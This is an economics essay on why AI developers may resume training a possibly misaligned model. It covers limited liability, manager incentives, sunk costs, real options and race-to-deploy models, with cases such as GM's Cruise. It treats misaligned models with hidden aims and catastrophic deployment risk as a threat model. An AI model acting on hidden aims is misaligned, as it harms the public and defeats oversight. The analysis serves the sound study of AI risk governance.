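Shareholders have *limited liability*, so they can lose what they invested but nobody can claim their other property. If a company is worth V and owes D, its shareholders own V − D when that is positive and nothing otherwise. Their shares therefore resemble a call option on the company with the debt as its exercise price. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, used this to explain why owners of an indebted company may prefer a risky project even when it reduces the company's total value. Economists call this *risk-shifting*. In an invented example, a company owes 80 and can choose between two plans:

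| Plan | Value of the company | Shareholders expect | Lenders expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Risky | 160 or 20, equally likely | 40 | 50 |

The risky plan lowers the company's expected value by 10, but the shareholders gain 20 because the lenders lose 30. Lenders can protect themselves by charging more interest or by forbidding certain projects in the loan contract. People harmed by an AI model usually have no contract with its developer, so they can do neither.

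*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies companies and individuals who cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. Similarly, an electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. Shavell concludes that such parties take on too many risky activities and take too little care with them.

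The second effect can be large. Suppose an AI developer can reduce the chance of a catastrophe to 5/(1 + x) percent by spending x billion on safety. A catastrophe would do 10,000 billion of harm, which the company must pay for up to the value of its assets. It will choose x to minimise its safety spending plus its expected payment.

| Company's assets ($ billion) | Safety spending ($ billion) | Remaining chance of catastrophe |
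|---|---|---|
| 20 or less | 0 | 5% |
| 100 | 1.2 | 2.2% |
| 1,000 | 6.1 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 21.4 | 0.2% |

Only the company in the last row spends what society would want. Shavell finds that the problem is smaller under a *negligence* rule, which makes a company pay only if it took too little care. In this example, any company with assets above 2,500 would then spend the full 21.4, because doing so frees it from liability. But a court can apply that rule well only if it knows how much care was enough, and experts disagree about that for misaligned AI.

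Real developers have far less than 10,000. OpenAI said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's funds before its stock-market listing at $131 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Victims could also claim the business itself, but a company that had just caused a catastrophe might not be worth much.

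OpenAI has also promised to buy about $750 billion of computing power, and Anthropic, by Mowshowitz's count, about $800 billion. These promises resemble debt in that shareholders get only what remains after the company has paid. If a company could keep its promises only by releasing a very successful model, its shareholders would have the same reason to gamble as those in the first table.

### What managers stand to lose

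Managers, not shareholders, decide whether to pause a training run, and they have their own gains and losses. Suppose a manager would gain 1 from a successful release and lose 2, in pay and reputation, from a disastrous one. At a 25 percent chance of misalignment, continuing is worth (0.75 × 1) − (0.25 × 2) = +0.25 to the manager but −10 to the company. The manager expects to gain from continuing whenever the probability of misalignment is below one third.

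Managers can also be more cautious than shareholders, because an investor can spread money over many companies but a manager has only one career. If a manager would lose more than five times as much from a disaster as they would gain from success, they should stop sooner than the company should. The harder problem is that colleagues can see the losses from a pause but not the disaster it prevents, so they may be unable to tell a manager who saved the company from one who wasted six months.

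A stock-market listing can increase the pressure for quick results. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* that OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, a week after Anthropic. Anthropic listed first and raised $81 billion, the most any company has raised in a public offering. OpenAI plans to follow in 2027, but its annualised revenue in November was about $50 billion, nearly 20 percent below its internal forecast.

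In early December, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo that a public company would face more scrutiny of its business figures and that most projects should aim to pay off within about six months. NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), a Turkish news report, relays Bloomberg's account of the memo. A six-month target would be hard to reconcile with a year of safety research before further development, as in Gan's plan, though the report doesn't show that OpenAI has shortened any safety test.

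Investors also learn mainly about risks to themselves. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic wrote little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. The company did warn of catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. But a prospectus exists to help investors price shares, and other people's losses affect that price only if the company might have to pay for them.

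### Does anything else close the gap?

Founders and staff would suffer in a catastrophe too, but including the value of their lives makes little difference to the company's calculation. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so the lives of 5,000 employees would add $50 billion to the private loss and lower the break-even probability only from 16.7 to 11.8 percent.

However, founders can also count their own deaths as a loss. Someone who would refuse a 3.6 percent chance of dying for more money should also refuse to resume work if misalignment would kill everyone. This argument is strongest for human extinction, where founders and strangers face the same loss. It gives founders little reason to avoid a disaster that kills a million people elsewhere. It also fails if the founders are wrongly confident that their model is safe, or if they would accept a high risk of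 dying for wealth and fame.

A damaged reputation can cost a company money long before a catastrophe, for example if customers leave after a minor accident. But the company can't lose more than it is worth. OpenAI's latest financing valued it at $1,250 billion. If a misaligned model would destroy all of that value and a sound one would add only $20 billion, the break-even probability would be 1.6 percent, and the company shouldn't resume after a single clean test. A high valuation can therefore make a company careful. It has less effect if the valuation depends on the new model succeeding, because the gain from a sound model would then be larger, and a gain of $250 billion would bring the break-even probability back to 16.7 percent.

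Regulation could go further by making the company pay in advance for the danger it creates. Suppose a government required the company to insure the 9,900 of losses that would fall on other people. At a 3.6 percent chance of misalignment, a fair premium would be about 354, far more than the 16 the company expects to gain by resuming. Few companies would buy such insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who insured against a $100,000 liability would spend seven-tenths of the premium covering losses they would never have had to pay.

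*Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken it when they can't. An insurer can check whether a factory has sprinklers much more easily than whether a model has hidden aims. The insurer would also need $9,900 billion to pay the claim, so insurance could cover moderate AI accidents more credibly than the worst ones.

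Some companies have also written social losses into their charters. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to list its shares, describes the company as a public benefit corporation whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can elect most of the board.

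Giving outsiders' losses even a small weight can change the directors' decision. In the example, they should refuse to resume after one clean result if they count each dollar others would lose as at least 4.5 cents. But the duty to balance these interests doesn't specify how much weight each one gets. A board could count each dollar of outsiders' losses as 1 cent, resume work, and believe in good faith that it had balanced the interests correctly.

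Who controls the company matters as much as its purpose. Anthropic's founders hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, and Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objects that ordinary shareholders will have no say and must trust the founders to do the right thing. The same arrangement would protect founders who chose an expensive pause from shareholders who wanted to continue. The charter therefore makes it easier for cautious founders to act on the social loss but does much less to restrain reckless ones.

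### How much risk would be worth running for everyone?

The social loss of 10,000 was an invented figure, equal to a million lives at $10 million each. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that he published as an article in 2024, asks how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for faster economic growth. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by a proportion g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Society should use it for another year as long as

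g > δ × v(c),

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 and that yearly consumption is about $40,000 per person, so v is about 6.

Fudenberg and Koh's rule for a single firm has the same form, with profit in place of consumption and 1 in place of v. For a 5 percent gain, a society with v = 6 should therefore accept a risk of only about 0.8 percent, about a sixth of what the firm should accept. This is because people value their lives at more than the money they spend, whereas a firm in that model has only its profits to lose.

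As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and v rises, so at some point society should stop. How soon depends on risk aversion, which Jones measures with γ. When consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar halves if γ is 1 and falls to a quarter if γ is 2. Jones assumes that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and carries a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent, in which case society should stop when v reaches 10. If γ is 1, that takes 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold and the total risk of extinction reaches 33 percent. If γ is 2, it takes four and a half years and the total risk is 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, society should not use the AI at all for either value of γ.

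Jones calls these yearly risks "completely made up", so in his second model he calculates the largest one-time risk that society should accept to have AI rather than 2 percent growth without it.

| Risk aversion (γ) | AI raises growth to 10% | AI makes consumption infinite at once | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
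| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite consumption adds so little in the lower rows because consumption can raise wellbeing only up to a limit when γ is above 1. In Jones's figures, the average American's wellbeing is 6 when γ is 2, and no amount of money could raise it above 7. This limit doesn't apply to longer lives, which offset the risk of extinction directly because both change how long people can expect to live.

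If misalignment would mean extinction, the 3.6 percent risk that remains after a clean test is acceptable in the first column when γ is 2 but not when it is 3. In the last column, even the 25 percent risk before the test is acceptable. Counting everyone's losses also means counting everyone's gains, so it doesn't always make the answer stricter.

The last column does not justify releasing a suspect AI model, because Jones's analysis, like Bostrom's simplest model, compares using AI only with never using it. Jones notes that delaying until the risk is lower may be best. He also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and people who think extinction is worse should accept less risk.

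The weight given to future people also matters, and increasing it can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises it from 30 to 91 percent, because many future generations would enjoy the longer lives.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will develop AI anyway and asks how much society should spend to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American output per head. His main case assumes a 1 percent chance of extinction at the end of a decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable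 part. Under these assumptions, and counting only people alive today, society should spend 15.8 percent of its output on safety every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

The best amount to spend falls to 8.3 percent of output if the initial risk is half as large, and to 5.9 percent if spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with a wide range of assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent, but it was zero in a third of the simulations because the risk was tiny or spending did too little to reduce it. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari praises the paper as bold but stresses the "huge uncertainty" about its inputs. The result depends heavily on how much a given amount of spending improves safety, which nobody has measured.

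A column in DT Next puts actual spending at 0.03 percent of what Jones thinks society could justify. The difference between private and social losses would lead one to expect a large gap. A company worth $1.25 trillion should pay at most $12.5 billion to remove a 1 percent chance of losing everything. The 340 million Americans should be willing to pay $100,000 each, or $34 trillion in total, to remove a 1 percent chance of dying. Jones thinks the market will almost certainly get this wrong without intervention, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

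## Should money already spent affect the decision?

The worked example of a possibly misaligned model left out what the company had already spent on it. This is correct under the standard rule, because a sunk cost is the same whether the company stops or continues.

Suppose a training run costs $10 billion, and the company has spent $9 billion when it learns that the finished model will probably bring in only $4 billion. The project as a whole would lose $6 billion, but finishing it costs only $1 billion more and brings in $4 billion, so the company should finish. If it expected the model to bring in only $0.5 billion, it should stop, however much it had already spent.

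Being close to the end does matter, because it leaves less to pay. Suppose a sound model would bring in 21 and a misaligned one would lose the company 99, before the cost of completing the run. If p is the probability of misalignment and c is the remaining cost, finishing has an expected value of

21(1 − p) − 99p − c = 21 − 120p − c.

With 9 still to pay, the company should finish only if p, the probability of misalignment, is below 10 percent. With 1 still to pay, the limit is 16.7 percent, as in the earlier example. A company that sees a warning sign late in a run can therefore accept a somewhat higher p than one that sees it early. But even if the rest of the run were free, the limit would be only 17.5 percent, so being nearly finished can't justify continuing at a 25 percent probability of misalignment.

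People find it hard to ignore money already spent. In 1985 Arkes and Blumer asked 48 people to imagine that their company had almost used up a $10 million budget for a plane that radar can't detect. The work was 90 percent complete when a rival began selling a faster and cheaper one. Forty-one said they would spend the last 10 percent of the budget. Arkes and Blumer asked another 60 people whether they would spend $1 million on the same inferior plane with nothing already invested, and only 10 said yes. Some of the second group may have refused for the sensible reason that they doubted $1 million was enough to build a plane.

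Arkes and Blumer also quote a nuclear-industry executive who wanted to start building power plants before opponents noticed. He said that once enough steel and concrete was in the ground, "no one in their right mind will stop us". They call this reasoning irrational, but his prediction may have been right because every month of building reduces the remaining cost. An executive who expects the board to doubt a training run could use the same tactic.

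### When past spending bears on the future

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that it is often rational to react to sunk costs because of what they reveal, their effect on reputation, or limits on money and time. These cases are consistent with the rule that sunk costs should be ignored, because in each one the past spending has changed something about the future, and the company should count that change.

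Past spending can help predict what the rest of a project will cost. If the first nine-tenths of a training run cost twice its budget, the last tenth probably will too, so heavy spending can be a reason to stop. It can also be a reason to continue. Baliga and Ely (2011) suggest in *Mnemonomics* that someone who has forgotten why they began a project can treat a large initial outlay as a sign that they had good reasons. In their experiment, participants who had spent more were less willing to continue, but the effect reversed when the experimenters restricted what participants could remember. An AI developer keeps records of why it approved a training run, so it shouldn't need to infer the reasons from how much it spent.

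Past spending can limit a company's options by leaving it short of money. Suppose the company had 10, has spent 9, and now learns of a better design that would cost 4 and bring in 7. Finishing the old model would cost 1 and bring in 3. The new design would net 3 and the old model 2, but the company can't pay for the new design or borrow the difference, so it should finish the old model. The decision depends on the 1 it has left, and would be the same if the company had lost the 9 in a fire.

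Abandoning a project can also damage the company's reputation. Lenders may charge more if they think the company drops projects too easily, and the board should count that future cost. A manager may also want to avoid admitting that the project was a bad idea. The board should ignore this, because the manager's embarrassment costs the company nothing. Damage to the company's reputation can be hard to separate from the manager's embarrassment when the manager estimates the damage.

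O'Brien and Folta (2009), in *Sunk costs, uncertainty and market exit*, defend managers who take sunk costs into account. They argue that a company that leaves a market may have to pay to re-enter it, and in the threshold models this cost justifies tolerating some losses. Strictly, though, the company is avoiding a future cost, and its past spending only helps to estimate that cost.

The amount already spent on a training run can be a poor estimate of the cost of restarting it. Suppose a company stops after spending 9, and there is a 30 percent chance that later research will show the model was sound. If the company deleted the model, it would have to spend another 9 to rebuild it, which adds an expected 2.7 to the cost of stopping. If it saved a copy, it could resume for almost nothing. Better chips and methods may also make the same training cheaper. The company would still have lost time,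 and O'Brien and Folta point out that a company competing through innovation falls behind while it is out of the market, even if it recovers all its capital. It would also have to guard the stored copy, because a thief could run it.

### Which costs would stopping save?

AI developers have promised to spend far more than they have spent so far. OpenAI has promised roughly $750 billion for computing power, and Anthropic roughly $800 billion. This money is not sunk, because the companies haven't paid it yet, but it is not fully avoidable either. The contracts can last much longer than a pause of several months. One that OpenAI and Amazon announced in November 2025 covered $38 billion over seven years.

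| Item | What the company can't recover | What stopping could save |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power already used | All of it | Nothing |
| Chips it owns | The fall in their value since purchase | Their resale price or rent |
| Chips it rents under contract | Past payments | Whatever the supplier will cancel or another user will pay |
| Power and data-centre leases | Past payments and any fitting-out | Usually little, unless someone takes over the lease |
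| Research staff | Past pay and the cost of hiring them | Future pay, though their knowledge leaves with them |

Contracts make it easy to overstate the cost of a pause. In an invented example, a company must pay 4 this year for chips it planned to use for training that would be worth 6 to it. If it pauses and leaves the chips idle, it loses the 6. An executive might add the 4 spent on idle chips and put the cost of the pause at 10, but the company pays that 4 whether or not it trains. Finding another use for the chips would reduce the cost below 6.

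| What happens to the chips | What the company gets back | Cost of the pause |
|---|---|---|
| They stand idle | 0 | 6 |
| Another user rents them at 70 percent of the contract price | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| The supplier cancels this year's payment | 4 | 2 |
| They serve the company's own customers | 5 | 1 |

These differences can decide whether a pause is worthwhile. In the misalignment example, a test that caught most misaligned models but also failed most sound ones was worth 3.5. If chips were the only cost, pausing to run that test would be worthwhile in every case except the one where the chips stand idle. The company could also use the chips for safety research, which brings in no money but may produce a better test. In Gan's scenario, a pause did much more good when the company used its spare computing power this way.

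The cost of abandonment depends on what the company gives up. If it drops one model and trains another, it can keep using the chips. If it leaves AI altogether with five years of the contract remaining, it still owes 20 for chips it no longer needs. Renting them out at 70 percent of the contract price would leave a loss of 6. If several developers quit at once and the rent fell to 40 percent, the loss would be 12. AI chips and the buildings designed for them are specialised assets, with many uses within AI but little use outside it. Pausing training may therefore cost little, even though leaving the industry is expensive.

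Intel faced a similar choice in 1985, when it stopped making memory chips, the product it had built its business on. According to O'Brien and Folta, Intel had little to lose by leaving because it could move its manufacturing resources and research skills into microprocessors. It kept making memory chips for a while after the losses began because the transfer took time. A developer that moves chips from training models to running them for customers has even less to rebuild, provided customers want more of its existing models at close to the current price.

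Staff are harder to set aside than chips. A company could save on pay during a pause by dismissing them, but it would then have to rebuild the team. Even if it keeps everyone on full pay, some will leave because they want to build new models. If 100 researchers leave and replacing each one costs $5 million, the pause costs another $0.5 billion. That is small compared with the other figures here, but it doesn't include the value of what they take to a rival.

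Large commitments can still limit how long a company can pause. If it needs income from a new model to pay for next year's computing power, a long pause could bankrupt it. In that case, the board should compare its cash with the payments due during the pause. The $750 billion total is not very useful for this comparison, because most of it falls due later and would pay for chips the company could still use.

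### Do people throw good money after bad?

Psychologists call it *escalation of commitment* when people put more resources into a failing course of action because they are already committed to it. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to play an executive dividing a research budget between two parts of a company. Some students chose which division received an initial $10 million, while others inherited that choice. Students who had chosen a division and then learned that it had done badly gave it about $13 million of a further $20 million. The other groups gave the division that had received the first $10 million between $8 million and $9.5 million.

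Staw's students were spending imaginary money, but Arkes and Blumer used real money in a test at a college theatre, where they gave randomly chosen season-ticket buyers a discount. In the first half of the season, buyers who had paid full price saw about 4.1 plays on average, compared with 3.3 for those who had paid less. The difference had largely disappeared by the second half.

Later experiments have made the effect look less dependable. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) tried to replicate Staw's result and failed. Friedman, Pommerenke, Lukose and colleagues (2007), in *Searching for the Sunk Cost Fallacy*, found only a small and erratic effect, despite considerable effort to produce one. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, found that when people's choices affected their earnings, those who had invested more at the start were less likely to continue.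 The usual bias did appear in hypothetical scenarios.

Executives may still be influenced by money already spent, because their incentives differ from those of students in a laboratory. A student who continues loses their own small payment, whereas an executive spends shareholders' money and may have a career tied to the project. Records of what companies did are more useful here, although other explanations are harder to rule out.

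### Gold mines and business exits

Gold mines are useful for studying option theory because their owners can close them when the price falls and reopen them later. In *When are real options exercised?* (1999 working paper, published as an article in 2002), Moel and Tufano followed 285 North American mines from 1988 to 1997. The gold price fell from about $470 an ounce in 1988 to $330 in 1993, and the share of mines closed for economic reasons rose from 4 to 16 percent. Few of the closed mines reopened when the price recovered. An average mine had a 91.5 percent chance of being open if it had been open the year before, and a 16 percent chance if it had been closed.

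Option theory predicts that open mines will tend to stay open and closed mines will tend to stay closed when closing and reopening are expensive. An owner influenced by past spending might keep an open mine running, but that would not explain why closed mines stayed closed. A general reluctance to change anything would explain both. Volatility provides a sharper test because a manager who compared only expected receipts and costs would ignore it. Moel and Tufano found that a typical rise in gold-price volatility increased an open mine's chance of staying open from 91.5 to 94 percent. This small effect gives some support to option theory.

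They also checked whether mines that had cost more to build were more likely to stay open, as a simple sunk-cost bias would predict. They found no relationship, though they had construction costs for only about half the mines. The result doesn't support option theory either, because they had expected expensive mines to cost more to close and reopen, which should also have made companies less likely to close them.

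The standard option model doesn't account for one of Moel and Tufano's findings. A company was more likely to keep a mine open if its other mines were cheap to run. An open mine had a 96.2 percent chance of staying open if the company's other mines had average costs, but a 92.6 percent chance if their costs were one standard deviation higher. If shared equipment were the reason, the effect would probably be stronger for mines in the same state or province, but it wasn't. Moel and Tufano suspect that the effect reflects how these companies allocate capital. Managers dislike closing mines and laying people off, and profits elsewhere may let them delay doing so.

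O'Brien and Folta tested the theory across American industry using 167,795 yearly observations of business units at 16,447 companies between 1985 and 2003, and identified 4,038 exits. They measured an industry's uncertainty by the volatility of its companies' share prices. They could not observe sunk costs directly, so they assumed these were high for a business that competed through innovation in a research-heavy industry and had little in common with the company's other businesses.

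For businesses with high sunk costs, moving from very low to very high uncertainty reduced the predicted chance of exit by about 93 percent. Where sunk costs were low, greater uncertainty slightly increased the chance of exit. O'Brien and Folta argue that this pattern fits option theory better than bias or poor management, because a manager looking for an excuse to stay could cite uncertainty whether sunk costs were high or low.

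That argument is good but not decisive. Managers attached to past spending may persist only when they have both a large investment to defend and enough uncertainty to hope for a recovery, which would produce the same pattern. Research-heavy businesses may also attract more optimistic managers. The results show that companies behave broadly as they should under option theory, but they don't establish that option value is the reason.

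### Takeovers and drug trials

To isolate sunk-cost bias, a researcher needs a sunk cost that changes for reasons unrelated to the decision. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) uses takeovers in which the buyer pays with a fixed number of its own shares. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay a million shares worth $100 each. If a rise in the stock market lifts the share price to $108.50 before the deal closes, the buyer pays $108.5 million instead of $100 million for the same business.

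Guenzel compared acquisitions from the same year that saw different market movements between agreement and completion. An increase in this accidental cost from the 25th to the 75th percentile reduced the rate at which buyers later sold the business by 8 to 9 percent. Two results suggest that this effect came from the price paid, rather than from a rising market making the business more valuable. Market movements after completion had no such effect, and neither did movements before completion in deals with a fixed dollar price, where they could not change what the buyer paid.

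Option theory can't easily explain this. The extra payment doesn't make it more expensive to buy the business back, and it isn't evidence of how well the business will do. The effect was also 30 to 50 percent smaller after the chief executive who made the acquisition had left. This is the best evidence that past spending itself sways experienced executives, although Guenzel could not precisely estimate how much their reluctance to sell cost shareholders.

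Drug development is closer to AI development, because a company pays for a project in stages and gets test results between them. In *Excess Commitment in R&D*, Guenzel and Liu (2024) studied more than 10,000 clinical trial projects that American companies began between 1985 and 2019. They measured unplanned delays using the expected end dates that companies register for trial phases. On average, companies stopped 31 percent of projects after a phase. A delay one standard deviation longer reduced that rate by 4 percentage points.

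Long delays were not associated with better drugs or with more experiments on dosage, as they might have been if the researchers were using the time to learn about the drug. Guenzel and Liu also looked at delays caused by hospitals becoming busy with other trials, and found a similar effect. The effect was twice as strong when the same chief executive was in charge throughout the phase. An AI developer whose training run has taken six months longer than planned should therefore distrust its growing determination to finish.

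The results for patients were less clear. Delayed projects crowded out new ones, but the extra persistence also helped some drugs for previously untreatable diseases reach the market. Guenzel and Liu found at most a small, statistically insignificant increase in harmful side effects. Their data therefore give clearer evidence that excessive commitment wasted money and opportunities than that it harmed patients. This offers AI developers little reassurance, because a regulator has to approve a drug before patients can buy it, while AI systems generally don't need such approval before release.

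Managers may also continue weak projects without caring about past spending. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, compared large drug companies with young ones that had no product on the market and only one or two in development. Trials in Phase I test a drug's safety, those in Phase II also test whether it works, and those in Phase III repeat this with many more patients. Suppose Phase II costs I and succeeds with probability p, in which case the drug is worth X. If the company can sell the drug for A without running the trial, it should go ahead when

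pX − I ≥ A.

A manager who would lose their position if the project ended gets a private benefit b from continuing, so they go ahead when pX − I + b ≥ A. If p is 0.2, X is 100, I is 25 and A is zero, the trial loses 5 on average, but a manager with a private benefit of 8 would still run it. A manager at a large company has other drugs to choose from, so no single trial matters as much to them.

Guedj and Scharfstein followed 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002.

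| | Large companies | Young companies | Young companies with large cash reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs that went from Phase I to Phase II | 45.3% | 61.4% | 75.6% |
| Patients whose tumours shrank in Phase II | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Phase II drugs that went on to Phase III | 34.9% | 13.6% | 3.2% |

Young companies pushed more drugs into Phase II and got worse results. Inexperience could partly explain this, but private benefits more easily explain why inexperienced companies with more cash did even worse. Outside investors would refuse to pay for a bad trial, but a manager with cash doesn't need to ask them. Guedj and Scharfstein note that b could also represent a manager's excessive optimism. Neither private benefits nor optimism involves sunk costs, so teaching these managers to ignore past spending would not change their decisions.

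A frontier AI developer is much bigger than these young companies but resembles them in some ways. It may depend on a single line of models, its leaders' positions may depend on the next model, and the largest developers have plenty of cash. Unlike these companies, it can often retrain a model or return to an earlier version, so its managers have alternatives to defending the current one.

### General Motors and Cruise

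After an accident, General Motors (GM) paused an AI project and later abandoned it. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, GM's self-driving subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless service everywhere else.

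GM kept the project going. Cruise's chief executive resigned in November, and in December the company dismissed about 900 people, nearly a quarter of its staff. GM planned to cut spending on Cruise by about $1 billion in 2024. In the spring, Cruise put cars back on the road with human drivers, and in June GM invested another $850 million.

On December 10, 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business. It had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since buying it in 2016, according to news reports. GM cited the time and money needed to expand the business and the growing competition among robotaxi companies. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year and planned to move Cruise's technology and engineers into driver-assistance systems for private cars.

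These reasons all concern the future, as the sunk-cost rule requires. GM compared the spending it could still avoid with what the business was likely to earn, and it had another use for some of what it had built. The more specialised assets kept less of their value. In July 2024, GM had shelved the Origin, a Cruise vehicle designed without a steering wheel, at a cost of about $600 million.

The 14 months between the accident and the exit are harder to judge. The $850 million may have given Cruise a reasonable chance of recovery, or GM may have been putting off admitting that the project had failed. Outsiders can't tell which. GM gave commercial reasons for leaving and did not cite safety. But the accident probably contributed to those reasons, because Cruise lost its California permits and more than a year of progress as a result, while its main rival, Waymo, kept expanding.

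In August 2025, Bloomberg reported that GM was trying to hire back some former Cruise employees to develop self-driving cars for private owners. GM had saved their pay by closing Cruise, but now it had to compete to rehire them.

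## What changes if a rival will not stop?

While Cruise's cars were off the road, Waymo kept expanding. Most of the models discussed so far leave out rivals or treat them as a fixed deadline. A company has less reason to wait when a rival keeps going, because the rival may take the prize in the meantime. *Preemption* means acting earlier than one would without a rival, to avoid being second.

### How a rival shortens the wait

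*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) studies two firms that can each adopt a new technology. Both would like to wait because its cost is falling, but the first to adopt earns a monopoly profit until the other follows. *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (Steg, 2015) gives figures for this model. With the money amounts multiplied by 100, the technology costs 100 today, and the cost falls by about 8 percent a year. A firm earns 3 a year from the technology while it alone has it, and each firm earns 1.2 a year once both have it. The interest rate is 2 percent.

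With these figures, a firm with no rival should adopt after 15 years. A firm with a rival should also adopt in year 15 if it is sure of going first, and the rival should follow in year 26 or 27. The technology is then worth 36 today to the first firm and 28 to the second. But the second firm would rather have the 36, so it would adopt just before year 15, and the first would respond by moving earlier still. This continues back to about year 7, when adopting is so expensive that going first is also worth only 28. The contest therefore costs the first firm 8 without benefiting the second.

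*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds 2000, published in 2002) adds uncertainty. Two firms can each pay for research, and the first to succeed wins a patent of uncertain value, as in Weeds's 1999 model. In an invented case, research costs 100 and takes two years on average, the discount rate is 5 percent, and the patent's value has no drift and a volatility of 20 percent. By her formulas, research breaks even when the patent is worth 110. A firm with no rival should wait until it is worth 205, but with a rival, one of the firms will start at 111. Competition removes almost all the value of waiting, so that firm starts close to the break-even point, where the NPV rule would have it start.

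Competition can also lead a firm to wait instead of preempting its rival. In Huisman and Kort's *Strategic investment in technological innovations* (2003), new technologies keep arriving, and firms choose which one to adopt as well as when. A firm that lets its rival go first may then adopt a better technology.

### When both rivals hold back

Steg's second set of figures makes going first less attractive. Each firm already earns 0.6 a year before anyone adopts, and a firm that has the technology alone earns 2.2 instead of 3. Each firm's expected payoff is 42 if both wait until year 35, but only 41 if it adopts alone at the best moment, so neither has a reason to adopt earlier. They wait 12 years longer than a firm with no rival would.

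This depends on the firms trusting each other. If each fears that the other is about to adopt, one of them will adopt in year 13, and both will end up with 35.

Weeds found a similar result for research. Starting first gives a firm a better chance of winning the patent, but it also brings the rival into the race sooner, so both firms may hold back. Delay is more likely when the patent's value is volatile, research is slow to succeed or the discount rate is high.

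Two AI developers might hold back in this way if each earned good profits from its existing models and expected the other to match any new release within weeks. They are less likely to hold back if each thinks the winner will keep the whole market.

### A disaster that harms both firms

None of these models includes a catastrophe. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, adds one that harms both competitors equally, whichever of them causes it. The model uses five quantities:

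- V is the value of the AI system if it is safe.
- p is the probability that it is safe (in earlier sections, p was the probability of misalignment).
- D is what each firm loses in a disaster.
- I is the cost of deploying the system.
- S is the share of the value that goes to the firm that did not deploy first.

The leader, which deploys first, expects

(1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I,

and the follower expects

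SpV − (1 − p)D.

Each firm wants to lead if the first amount is larger than the second. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − p)D, is the same in both, so it cancels. Firms therefore deploy once V reaches

I / ((1 − 2S)p).

Deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only if V is above

(I + (1 − p)D) / ((1 − S)p).

The next table shows both levels for an invented case in which I is 1, p is 0.5 and the leader takes everything, so S is 0.

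| Loss to each firm in a disaster (D) | Value at which firms deploy | Value above which deployment is worthwhile | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| 100 | 2 | 102 | 100 |

Tan calls the range between the two levels the "suicide region". Suppose V is 5 and D is 10. The expected value is −3.5 for leading and −5 for following, so each firm tries to lead, although both would do better if neither deployed, since each would then get 0.

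The gap in the table is the second level minus the first. Tan subtracts them in the opposite order in the proof and gets the wrong sign, but the conclusion that the gap widens as D grows is correct. The firms deploy at the same point however large the disaster would be, so a larger disaster makes that decision worse.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that holds its fire can expect to survive. Waiting is then worth about 0 instead of −(1 − p)D, so D no longer cancels, and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. Because D does cancel in the AI race, Tan doubts that a limited accident would slow it, since developers would mainly learn that D is large. They might also learn that p is low, but this has little effect in the example. If p fell from 0.5 to 0.25, firms would deploy at 4 instead of 2.

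### A firm that thinks it is safer than its rival

Now suppose a firm believes that its own system is safe with probability p₁ and its rival's with probability p₂. If the leader takes everything, leading is better than following by

p₁V − I + D(p₁ − p₂).

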